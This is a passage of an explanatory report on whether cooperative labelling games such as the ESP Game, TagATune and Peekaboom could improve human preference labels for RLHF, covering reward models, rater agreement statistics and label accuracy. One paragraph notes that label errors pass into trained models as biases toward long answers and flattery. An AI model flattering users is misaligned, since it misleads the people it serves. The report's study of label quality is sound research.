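# Do cooperative labelling games produce better human preference labels for training AI?

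## What is a cooperative labelling game, and what is a preference label?

A game with a purpose is one that people play for fun while its designers keep what they type or click as useful data, such as labels. In many of these games, two strangers play as partners and win points only together, which makes the games cooperative. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built several of them between 2003 and 2008, mostly to collect descriptions of images and sounds that computers could not yet describe.

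A preference label records which of two or more outputs a person judged better. Companies that develop AI models collect large numbers of these labels and use them to steer what the models produce. The people who give the labels, called raters, usually work alone, and the question is whether they would give better labels as partners in a game. The idea is attractive because cooperative games have collected millions of labels from unpaid players, but those players were labelling things like the contents of a photograph, which is different from stating a preference.

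### One round of the ESP Game

The first of these games, the ESP Game, went online in August 2003. Its designers wanted to improve image search. Von Ahn and Dabbish explained in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) that search engines relied on the text around a picture, which was often scarce or misleading (Google's first image for "car" was a map of Chicago), and that labelling by hand was slow and expensive.

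A round begins when the server pairs waiting players at random. Partners don't learn each other's identity and cannot message each other. Both see the same image and type guesses, without seeing each other's, until they have both typed the same word. In the designers' example, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and then "purse". This match makes "purse" a label for the image, both players get points, and the next image appears. Each pair has two and a half minutes, and fifteen matches earn a large bonus. Partners can pass on a hard image only if both press the pass button.

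An image that earlier pairs have labelled comes with up to six taboo words, which are words those pairs agreed on. Players may not type these words, their plurals, or phrases that contain them. Pairs tend to agree first on something very general, like "man" or "picture", so the ban pushes later pairs towards more specific words. It also makes the game harder, and von Ahn (2006) notes in *Games with a Purpose* that a match is worth more points when the image has more taboo words.

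When two players' answers match, the players receive an agreement reward, meaning points or pay for matching. The designers also apply agreement filtering, which means they keep only the answers on which two people matched and discard the rest. In the example, they discard "bag", "brown" and "handbag", although each may be a true description of the picture. These games usually combine the reward and the filter, but designers could pay people for matching and keep every answer, or pay everyone the same and keep only the matches.

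The players' only instructions are to "think like each other" and type the same thing. They end up describing the image, though nobody asks them to, because it is the only thing the two strangers have in common and a related word is their best chance of a match. If two people who cannot talk both type "purse", there is most likely a purse in the picture. Later checks of the labels mostly supported this inference. Designers who want more certainty can accept a word only after several pairs have agreed on it. Von Ahn and Dabbish mention forty pairs as a strict threshold, though they ran the game with a threshold of one.

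However, players earn points for any match. If a large group agreed beforehand to type "a" for every image, they would score highly and the labels would be worthless. Von Ahn and Dabbish anticipated this. Random pairing makes it unlikely that two conspirators meet, the server doesn't pair players who share an internet address, and a sudden drop in the average time to a match would reveal a mass conspiracy. In that case, the server can pair players with recordings of earlier, honest games. These measures help keep the image as the players' only means of coordinating, and "purse" is a better guess than "a" only while that holds.

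### Three ways to make players cooperate

The ESP Game uses output agreement, a design in which two players see the same item, cannot talk, and score when their answers match. Games with a purpose can also use two other designs, input agreement and the inversion problem.

Input agreement grew out of a failed game design. *Input-Agreement* (Law and von Ahn, 2009) describes an early version of TagATune, a game for labelling sounds, that followed the ESP pattern. Two players heard the same thirty-second clip and typed descriptions until they matched. Often they never matched, because one player would type "cars on a street" and the other "traffic". Players passed 36% of the time, and the only strategy they found, other than luck, was to type something as general as possible, such as "music". A sound has many good descriptions, but a game that requires agreement rewards only the one that the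 partner also happens to choose.

In the version that Law and von Ahn released in 2008, each player hears a clip, which may or may not be the same as the partner's. Each types tags that the partner can see, and both then decide whether they are listening to the same clip. They score only if both decide correctly, and they earn more per round as their run of successes grows. Their tags no longer have to match, but they do have to help the partner decide. Players of this version passed on just 0.5% of rounds. The new game also included music, while the prototype had only sounds, and it had different players, but the difference in pass rates is so large that the change of rules very probably accounts for much of it. Law and von Ahn also argue that a game of this type has to be cooperative, because a player who could win at the partner's expense would have a reason to type misleading tags.

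The inversion problem gives the two players different jobs. In *Peekaboom* (von Ahn, Liu and Blum, 2006), one player, Boom, sees an image and a word, such as a photograph of a car and a dog with the word "dog". The other, Peek, starts with a blank screen. Boom clicks on the image to uncover small circles of it, Peek types guesses, and Boom can mark a guess as hot or cold. When Peek guesses the word, both players get the same number of points and swap roles. Boom does best by uncovering the dog and leaving the car hidden, so the clicks record where the dog is. The words come from the ESP Game, whose players had already labelled the image "dog" without marking the dog's location.

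All three designs are cooperative in the sense that the partners' scores rise together, but the scores depend on different things. The TagATune server stores whether the two clips are the same, and the Peekaboom server stores the word, so partners who mislead each other fail when the game checks their answers. An output-agreement game has no stored answer and can only check each partner's answer against the other's.

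A partial remedy is to mix in gold questions, which have known answers and are used to check whether a person is paying attention. In Peekaboom, von Ahn and colleagues used images they had annotated by hand, and threw away all the data from players who consistently got those images wrong. This method works as long as somebody can say what the right answer is.

Output agreement still applies most directly to preferences, because a player can pick one of two options. In Matchin, a game Law and von Ahn mention, each player sees a pair of images and picks the one they think their partner will prefer.

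### How raters label the outputs of an AI model

Preference labels supply the human judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training AI models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the first model further.

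Preferences are useful when a request has no single correct answer, unlike a question about who is president of the United States. Lambert's example is a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which he requested from two chatbots in February 2025. Both wrote a competent poem, and anyone can say which of the two they like more. It is also much easier to say which of two poems is better than to write a good one.

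In a typical set-up, the rater reads a conversation with the model, sees two possible replies side by side, and marks a preference. Some developers use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie, so the rater had to favour one reply. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone reduces these answers to a plain choice before training, with one reply chosen and the other rejected, so a slight preference for A is recorded the same way as a strong one.

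The raters are often professionals who work for specialised vendors and follow long written instructions. A modest contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. Ordinary users also supply labels when a chatbot shows them two replies and asks which they prefer. In both cases, a person's label doesn't depend on what anyone else said.

Preference labels can concern matters of fact. One reply may contain an error that the other avoids, and in mathematics developers can build the pairs automatically by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one. But Lambert points out that the chosen reply is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. It may be clearer, safer or less wrong, and both replies may be right or both wrong.

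### From labels to scores

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score outputs, whose scores then guide the training of another model. Usually it is itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number. The labels contain no numbers, though, only choices, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability that one output is preferred. If reply A has score $r_A$ and reply B has score $r_B$, then

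$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference matters. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose that 100 raters compare the two replies, and that 70 choose A and 30 choose B. Setting the probability to 0.7 and solving for the difference gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

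Training arrives at this number by trial and correction. For each label, the reward model scores both replies, and Lambert gives the standard penalty as minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. With equal scores, the penalty is about 0.69 for every label. With A ahead by 0.85, the average over the 100 labels falls to about 0.61, its minimum. With A ahead by 3, the average rises to about 0.95, because each of the 30 votes for B now adds a penalty of more than 3. The votes for B therefore limit the gap. If all 100 raters had chosen A, the penalty would keep shrinking as the gap grew, and no finite gap would minimise it.

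The formula makes the strong assumption that each reply has an underlying strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. A split of 70 to 30 could come from 100 people who are all slightly torn. It could also come from 70 people who firmly prefer A and 30 who firmly prefer B, in which case the 30 hold a minority taste, a sincere preference held by fewer than half of the people asked. Or perhaps 40 attentive raters all chose A while the other 60 clicked at random and split evenly. The reward model receives the same labels in each case and learns the same 0.85. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call the approach common and successful but find it unclear why a formula first developed for contests between players should suit a language model's replies, particularly when raters compare each reply with so few others.

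Once the reward model is trained, the raters take no further part. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Errors in the labels can therefore pass through the reward model into the language model. Lambert lists several that do, including a bias toward long answers and flattery.

Human preference labels are no longer the only signal that developers use. When a program can check an answer, developers can reward correct answers directly. AI models also now supply some of the preference labels, though the leading developers do not disclose what share. Human raters are left largely with questions like the goldfish poems.

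The logic of the ESP Game is less certain for preference labels. If two strangers both label a picture "purse", their match is evidence that it contains one, because there is a right answer and they are unlikely to make the same mistake. But when two raters both choose poem A, there may be no fact about which poem is better, and a third rater who prefers B need not be wrong. It is unclear what a match is evidence of in that case, and whether labels from people who earn points for matching would be better or worse to train on.

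## What would make one set of preference labels better than another?

Which labels are better depends on what they are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers give raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often without saying which they have in mind. Raters can stand in for the developers and judge as the developers would. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can represent the public, with some right to decide how a model should behave. Suppose the developers prefer poem A and a rater picks B. If the rater is standing in for the developers, the choice is a mistake, but if the rater is part of a sample of the public, it is evidence of what the public prefers.

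Researchers have several measures of label quality, and each suits some of these roles better than others.

### Accuracy on gold questions

People who do badly on gold questions are probably not reading. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour.

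Developers usually decide which preference label is right, and they may disagree with each other. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers tried their own task of picking the best of four texts and agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Their hired raters agreed with them 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on a sentiment task. A rater whose answer was marked wrong because it differed from one researcher's would often have agreed with another researcher.

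Developers can avoid this by using only pairs where one reply is obviously better, but then passing shows little more than that the rater was paying attention. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently still contradicted themselves on others.

### Agreement between raters

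Researchers can measure agreement between labellers without an answer key. They give two people the same pairs of replies and record how often both choose the same reply. If both clicked at random, they would agree half the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement figures in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

In older studies, raters usually agreed a little more than 70% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement between two raters comparing summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training labels and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning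 from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had selected those workers mainly for how well they wrote, and did not filter them on agreement.

Newer figures vary more, partly because the studies asked different questions. Raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed nearly 80% of the time, compared with a usual 60–75%. In *RMB* (2024), they agreed 70% of the time on which reply was more helpful and 86% on harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found 61.65% agreement on a single overall question, 69.00% on a separate question about helpfulness and 66.53% on one about safety, so some of the disagreement on the overall question probably came from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently. Ties also affect agreement rates. People comparing research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave exactly the same answer 44.0% of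 the time, but they chose opposite sides in only 10% of cases. In the rest, one of them had called a tie. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), agreement was 94.4% on ordinary prompts and 40.0% on prompts tailored to a particular user, though the second sample was so small that the margin of error was 43 points.

A high rate can also be nearly meaningless. Two annotators in *PairPref* (2026) gave the same answer to one question 97.75% of the time, but they almost always gave the same answer to every item, so chance alone would have produced 97.77%. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

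$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two annotators scored −0.010. A weighted version, common for preference scales, penalises a disagreement between "A is much better" and "B is much better" more than a one-step difference.

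Weighted kappas are much higher in some recent datasets than in others, and filtering explains much of the difference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the individual answers in two public datasets and found kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used direct comparisons that raters had made alongside their HelpSteer2 scores, with three to five raters per pair, and reported a kappa of 0.489 before filtering. Keeping only the three most similar answers for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average near zero then raised it to 0.878.

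Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that removing outliers improves agreement. It does, but it would do so whether the people removed were careless or simply had different tastes. The same caution applies to the 0.890 that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for over 40,000 pairs, after similar filtering. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), the researchers removed 15% of their samples because raters reached no consensus, and reported 0.701 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

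### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked at the disagreements that such filters remove. They counted a pair as diverging when raters chose different replies and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Three of the researchers then read samples of 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often several for one pair.

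The most common cause of disagreement between raters was the length of the replies, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, and vague prompts in 20% and 22%. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply was an introduction from a database server and the other was a command prompt, and the user could have meant either. Taste in creative writing was a cause in 14% and 22%. Errors in a reply, which one rater may miss or think unimportant, were a cause in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes by raters.

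That conclusion is probably right about many of these pairs, but the method could easily overstate it. The categories describe differences between two replies, and nearly any two replies differ in length or formatting. If a bored rater chose at random between a long reply and a short one, a reader looking for a cause would attribute the choice to length.

Raters' lack of expertise is another cause that is hard to see in the labels. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public rated the same 209 pairs. The trained group matched an AI judge 64% of the time and the public group 44%. The AI judge can be wrong too, but the gap suggests that the choice of raters makes a large difference. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming ones. They also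 discarded pairs with large disagreements, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. This filter treats differences of taste the same way as raters' mistakes.

### What an agreement rate of 58% can mean

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation between raters, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. An agreement rate mixes the two. Take a pair of replies on which 70% of answers favour A and 30% favour B. If A is the one right answer and each rater finds it 70% of the time, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

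$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$$

Now suppose there is no right answer, everyone is sincere, and 70% of the population prefers A. Two people picked at random both prefer A with probability 0.49 and both prefer B with probability 0.09, so they also agree 58% of the time. Kappa doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because over many such pairs of replies, with the favoured reply shown first half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.16 in both. Adding raters doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 70% more precise.

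Asking the same raters again does help. Suppose that they have forgotten their first answers, and that any errors are independent from one occasion to the next:

| Why 70% of answers favour A | Two raters agree | A rater repeats their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| A is right, and each rater finds it 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| 40% of raters attentively choose A, and 60% click at random | 58% | 70% |
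| 70% of raters firmly prefer A, and 30% firmly prefer B | 58% | 100% |

Few preference datasets contain such repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal. Even strong preferences were still some way from the last row of the table. These figures can't be compared with a rate of agreement between participants, because each participant judged replies to their own queries.

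Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated replies in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100. One person had given the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which somebody's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion to report. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, and the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. These cases all involve scores, and someone whose scores vary might still choose consistently between two replies.

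Consistent labels can still be wrong. If 30% of raters don't notice a bug in the code in reply B, they will choose B every time and look exactly like people with a minority taste. To tell the two groups apart, researchers could point out the bug and ask again, or give the pair to programmers. They could also check the raters' other choices, since somebody who likes B for its brevity should favour short replies elsewhere. Discussion may help too. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that gain may come from persuasion or politeness.

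Raters' explanations are less useful than they look. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI replies and then explain their choices. On some trials, the page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote justifications for the rejected reply.

### Predicting what other people choose

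Good labels should also help developers predict the preferences of people who did not supply them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. So the models were almost as accurate for new raters, at least for those hired by the same company.

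When people split 70–30 on a pair, always guessing the majority's choice will be right about an individual's label 70% of the time, which is the best anyone can do without knowing something about that individual. Using one random person's label to predict another's is right only 58% of the time. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset 56.1% of the time.

Developers can also ask raters directly what most people would prefer. Coyne considers such questions reasonable when the aim is to learn a community's standards. But suppose 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. If all the raters know that most people prefer A, they will all answer A, and the data won't show that anyone prefers B. The better raters are at predicting the majority, the more of the minority's preferences the data will miss.

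### Fidelity to the spread of opinion

If the labels are meant to represent a population that prefers response A to response B by 70% to 30%, they should show roughly the same split. Coyne points out that agreement is then the wrong test, because there is no reason to expect people to agree. The quality of the labels depends on who the raters are and how many see each pair. With ten randomly chosen raters, the standard error on the 70% is about 14 percentage points, and B ties or wins about 15% of the time. With 100 raters, the standard error is under 5 points. Many projects collect a single label per pair, which cannot show a split.

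Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences within every country in the values people wanted replies to express. They then released a dataset in which more than 2,500 sets of replies had at least ten raters each. When they drew sets of four replies from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a reply that expressed traditional values. In the other sets, people who would have chosen such a reply had no way to show it, and no choice of raters can fix that.

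Labels that accurately record what people prefer can still reflect bad judgements. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and a representative sample of people might well do the same.

### Performance of the reward model

Developers can judge preference labels by how well a reward model trained on them performs. Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of whether a model picks the better of two replies, about ten points above earlier models. Such scores depend heavily on the test. The HelpSteer2-Preference work had used an older test, RewardBench, which the HelpSteer3 paper calls no longer relevant. The best models had passed 95% on it, and the formatting of some mathematics questions revealed which answer was correct. Lambert's lecture calls accuracy on tests like these "a proxy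 for a proxy", because developers ultimately want a better language model.

Bad labels also reduce accuracy surprisingly little. Wu reversed 10% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset at random, and a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for the better and worse replies shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong.

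A test with one correct choice per pair does not reward labels for recording a minority taste, and may penalise them for it. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. The evidence from summaries is more favourable to keeping the disagreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement rates did not improve the reward model.

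## How accurate were the labels when the answers could be checked?

Anyone who can see a photograph can judge whether "purse" is a good label for it, so labels from the early games could be checked in a way that preferences rarely can. The games' designers reported good results, but most of their checks were small, and some were easier to pass than they sound.

### Labels for images

In its first four months, the ESP Game attracted 13,630 players, who produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. The average pair produced 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that at that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock would need 31 days to put one label on each of the 425 million images in Google's index.

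To check the labels, the researchers picked ten at random from those attached to more than eight images and looked at the images each one retrieved. Every image fitted its label. The first 14 results for "car", for example, all showed cars or parts of cars. This test would catch false labels, but it can't measure how many pictures of cars the players had failed to label "car".

Von Ahn and Dabbish also asked 15 people who had not played the game to type the six words that best described each of 20 images. For every image, they typed at least five of the game's six labels. This test was lenient, because a label passed if just one person typed it, and 15 people could type up to 90 different words for an image. A more impressive result is that the three words people typed most often were always among the game's labels, so the players had not missed the obvious descriptions.

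Another 15 people rated the first six labels for each of 20 images. On average, they would have used 5.1 of the six (85%) to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and thought only 0.1 (1.7%) had nothing to do with it. The images in both tests came from a set of 1,023 that already had more than five labels each. Pairs would have repeatedly skipped the most confusing images, so the tests probably left out the hardest cases.

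Peekaboom records where an object is, which allows a more exact comparison. For each of 50 images, von Ahn and colleagues drew a box around the areas that at least two players had uncovered and compared it with a box that a volunteer had drawn outside the game. The score was the area the two boxes shared divided by the total area they covered, so identical boxes would score 1 and separate boxes 0. The average was 0.754 and the lowest score was 0.552. Von Ahn and colleagues call the boxes very close, but they don't report how well the volunteers' boxes matched each other, although they had four for every image. If two volunteers' boxes typically scored 0.9 against each other, 0.754 would be mediocre.

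Von Ahn and colleagues also tested how accurately players pointed to objects. Boom can right-click to make a ripple appear on Peek's screen, for instance on an elephant's trunk when the word is "trunk". Three raters looked at one randomly chosen ripple for each of 50 images, and judged all 50 to be inside the right object. Each ripple came from a single player, so agreement filtering did not contribute to this accuracy. The rules of the game probably did, since a misleading ripple would have made it harder for Peek to guess the word. Averaging several players' ripples could even reduce accuracy. When the word is "eyes", some players point to one eye and some to the other, and von Ahn and colleagues found that the average position is not on an eye.

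### What a match adds

TagATune offers a more direct test of agreement filtering. Its players did not need to type the same tags, so Law and von Ahn could later compare tags that at least two players typed for a clip (confirmed tags) with tags that only one player typed (unconfirmed tags). They recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to judge the tags for 20 music clips, and kept the answers of the 80 who spent long enough to hear all the clips. These 80 people said they would use 78% of the confirmed tags to describe the music to someone who couldn't hear it, but only 52% of the unconfirmed ones. They judged 17% of the confirmed tags and 37% of the unconfirmed ones to be unrelated to the music.

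The confirmed tags were clearly better, but a typical clip had about 7 of them and 17 unconfirmed ones. Keeping only the confirmed tags would preserve five or six useful tags per clip and discard about nine other useful ones.

A simple calculation shows why a match improves accuracy. Take again the case in which A is the right answer and each player independently finds it 70% of the time, so that two players match 58% of the time. Among the matches, the share that are right is

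$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

Keeping only the pairs of answers that match raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%, but discards 42% of pairs. Each discarded pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, so out of 100 pairs, the filter removes 42 of the 60 wrong answers and 42 of the 140 right ones. If players were right less than half the time, the filter would lower accuracy. For example, if they were right 40% of the time, only 31% of the matches would be right.

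Designers can give the unmatched questions to new pairs until a pair matches. If all the questions are equally hard, this takes about 3.4 answers for each label kept. The majority answer from five people working independently would also be right 84% of the time. Agreement filtering needs fewer answers, but both methods improve accuracy by comparing independent answers, so the people answering don't have to be partners or be paid for matching.

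A match is much stronger evidence that a label is right when players can type any word. If 70% of players type the one right word and the other 30% are spread evenly over ten wrong words, two players match on a wrong word with a probability of $0.3^2/10 = 0.009$, and about 98% of matches are right. This helps explain why the ESP Game could accept a word after a single pair had agreed on it. In practice, a picture has many right words, so honest players often fail to match, but this reduces the number of labels more than their accuracy. A choice between two replies from an AI model is the least favourable case, because everyone who makes a mistake chooses the same wrong answer.

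The calculation also assumes that players make mistakes independently. If the same 30% of questions mislead everybody, any two players will always match, so the filter discards nothing and accuracy stays at 70%.

TagATune's players used tags to tell their partners what they had decided, typing "same" 12,610 times and "diff" 11,046 times. These words don't describe any music, but so many players had the same reason to type them that the words easily passed the two-player test. Law and von Ahn blame such words for most of the confirmed tags that were unrelated to the clip.

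### A mistake that most players shared

Phrase Detectives, a game from the University of Essex that went live in December 2008, has a harder task. Players read a text and decide what a highlighted phrase refers to, for instance by linking "He" to "This parrot". They play alone and without a time limit, so the game isn't cooperative in the way the ESP Game is, but they earn extra points later if other players agree with them. At least eight people interpret each phrase, and if they differ, at least four others vote on each interpretation.

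Chamberlain, Kruschwitz and Poesio (2009), in *Constructing An Anaphorically Annotated Corpus With Non-Experts*, compared the game's top answers with those of two experts on 154 phrases from Wikipedia articles. The game's answers matched one expert's 84.5% of the time and the other's 83.9%, while the experts' answers matched each other 94.1% of the time. In 60% of the cases where the game's answer differed from an expert's, the expert thought the players' answer was also possible. Counting these cases as correct would raise the game's score above 93%, but comparing that score with the experts' 94.1% slightly favours the game, because the experts' disagreements with each other were not re-examined in the same way.

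Some kinds of text were harder to label than others. *Phrase Detectives Corpus 1.0 Crowdsourced Anaphoric Coreference* (2016) reports less agreement on encyclopedia articles than on stories. Kappas ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 between experts and from 0.52 to 0.96 for players.

The players' errors also depended on the type of phrase. On phrases that introduce something new, which made up 70% of the sample, the game's labels matched the experts' about as often as the experts' labels matched each other. But some phrases only describe a thing that the text has already mentioned, like "a lumberjack" in "I wanted to be a lumberjack!" The game's labels for these phrases were all wrong, even though the experts agreed on every one.

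The problem persisted when the researchers had far more data. In *A Crowdsourced Corpus of Multiple Judgments and Disagreement on Anaphoric Interpretation*, Poesio, Chamberlain and colleagues (2019) compared the players' labels with experts' labels on 45 documents. The majority vote was right 82.9% of the time overall, but it found only 9.7% of the descriptive phrases. More votes would not have helped, because most players made the same mistake.

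Some players did recognise these phrases. Poesio and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each player is on each type of phrase and gives more weight to the reliable players. It found 72.4% of the descriptive phrases and raised overall accuracy to 92.2%. In many of these cases, the right answer came from a minority of players, so keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded it.

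Even on this task, two people could disagree without either being wrong. Players disagreed about 633 phrases in two of the Grimms' fairy tales. Two experts went through the tales and judged 80 of those phrases ambiguous. The statistical model was much better at finding the right answer than at detecting when a phrase had more than one. It identified only about a fifth of the ambiguous phrases, and more than half of the phrases it flagged were not ambiguous.

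### What the defences against cheating contribute

Random pairing helps keep partners' answers independent, as the calculation above assumes. The ESP Game starts new games only every 30 seconds, and Peekaboom every 10, so friends who log in at the same moment probably won't be paired with each other. But random pairing doesn't make anyone more careful or knowledgeable. It also mainly addresses a problem that agreement rewards create, since a rater who earns the same whatever anyone else answers has little reason to collude.

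Gold questions can improve accuracy directly by identifying raters who give bad answers. In the earlier example of 100 raters, 40 attentively choose A and 60 click at random. If A is right, agreement filtering raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. Using gold questions to identify and remove all 60 random clickers would raise it to 100%, and raters could answer these questions without a partner.

Phrase Detectives relies heavily on this method. New players work on texts that experts have already labelled, and move on to other texts only when they are accurate enough. By October 2022, 61,391 people had registered and just over 4,000 had passed this stage (Yu, Paun and colleagues, 2022, *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus*). Many of the others presumably lost interest before anyone could tell how accurate they were. The players who passed still missed most of the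 descriptive phrases, so the test didn't catch every weakness.

Von Ahn and colleagues thought in 2006 that gold questions would also keep automated players out of Peekaboom, because a program would have to recognise objects in images to play the game. Programs can now do that, so a correct answer to a gold question is no longer evidence that the player is human, though it is still evidence that the player's other answers are good.

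Collecting many answers to the same question reduces the effect of random errors. Yu and colleagues had about 20 judgements per phrase for the documents that players had finished, and 7.7 for the rest. A program trained on only the finished documents to work out what phrases refer to scored 66.1 out of 100 on a standard test. Adding the unfinished documents tripled the training data, but the score fell to 64.9. Too few judgements per phrase is a likely reason, although the unfinished documents were also much longer. When the researchers combined the players' answers with a program's answers, the score rose to 66.8. Getting players to finish the remaining documents would have taken an estimated 3 million more judgements, or about nine years.

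Collecting several answers to the same question doesn't require a game either. *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) describes a Mechanical Turk experiment in which the combined answers of four paid non-experts were as good as an expert's in recognising emotions. The 7,000 answers for that task cost two dollars.

### No control groups

None of these evaluations compared the game with the same task done by similar people outside it. Von Ahn and Dabbish came close by having 15 people describe images without playing, but they used those descriptions only to check the game's labels. They didn't ask what percentage of the 15 people's words the raters would have used. Comparing that percentage with the game's 85% would have suggested whether playing made the labels better or worse.

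The Peekaboom test has the same gap. It measured accuracy against the volunteers' boxes, so the game could match them but not score higher. The Phrase Detectives players differed from the experts in training as well as in setting. TagATune's confirmed and unconfirmed tags came from the same game, so the difference between them is good evidence for agreement filtering, but it doesn't show whether people type better tags with a partner than alone.

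The designers mostly wanted to know whether strangers would label things for fun and whether the labels would be good enough to use, and their evidence on both points is strong. By that standard, a game whose labels were only as good as those of paid workers would have been a success, even if cooperation had added nothing to the labels' accuracy.

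## Is it the cooperation that helps?

The ESP Game differs from ordinary labelling in having a partner, a clock, a score, and a rule that ties the score to the partner's answers. To find out whether cooperation improves labels, researchers have to give similar people the same task and change only that rule. A few teams have come close to doing this, mostly with university students, and have found little evidence that cooperation helps. In one study, people produced more good labels in five minutes with a plain form than with either a cooperative or a competitive game. Most comparisons of cooperative and competitive games have found little or no difference in accuracy. The clearest advantage of the games is that people like them, including the competitive ones.

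### Labelling pictures with and without a partner

For *Fight or Unite* (2011), Goh, Ang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built three programs for labelling the same 300 images and randomly assigned 103 students to them. Each program ran for five minutes and banned a few obvious words for each image. Thirty-three students used a plain program, typing one to five tags per image without points or a partner. Another 34 played a cooperative game much like the ESP Game, in which two players scored by typing the same tag. The other 36 played a competitive game, in which the first of two players to type a good tag won the points, and both then moved to a new image.

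Three researchers with degrees in library and information science had drawn up a list of good tags for each image, with an average of at least 30 tags. Students using the plain program typed an average of 19.24 listed tags, compared with 12.29 for players of the cooperative game and 13.67 for players of the competitive game.

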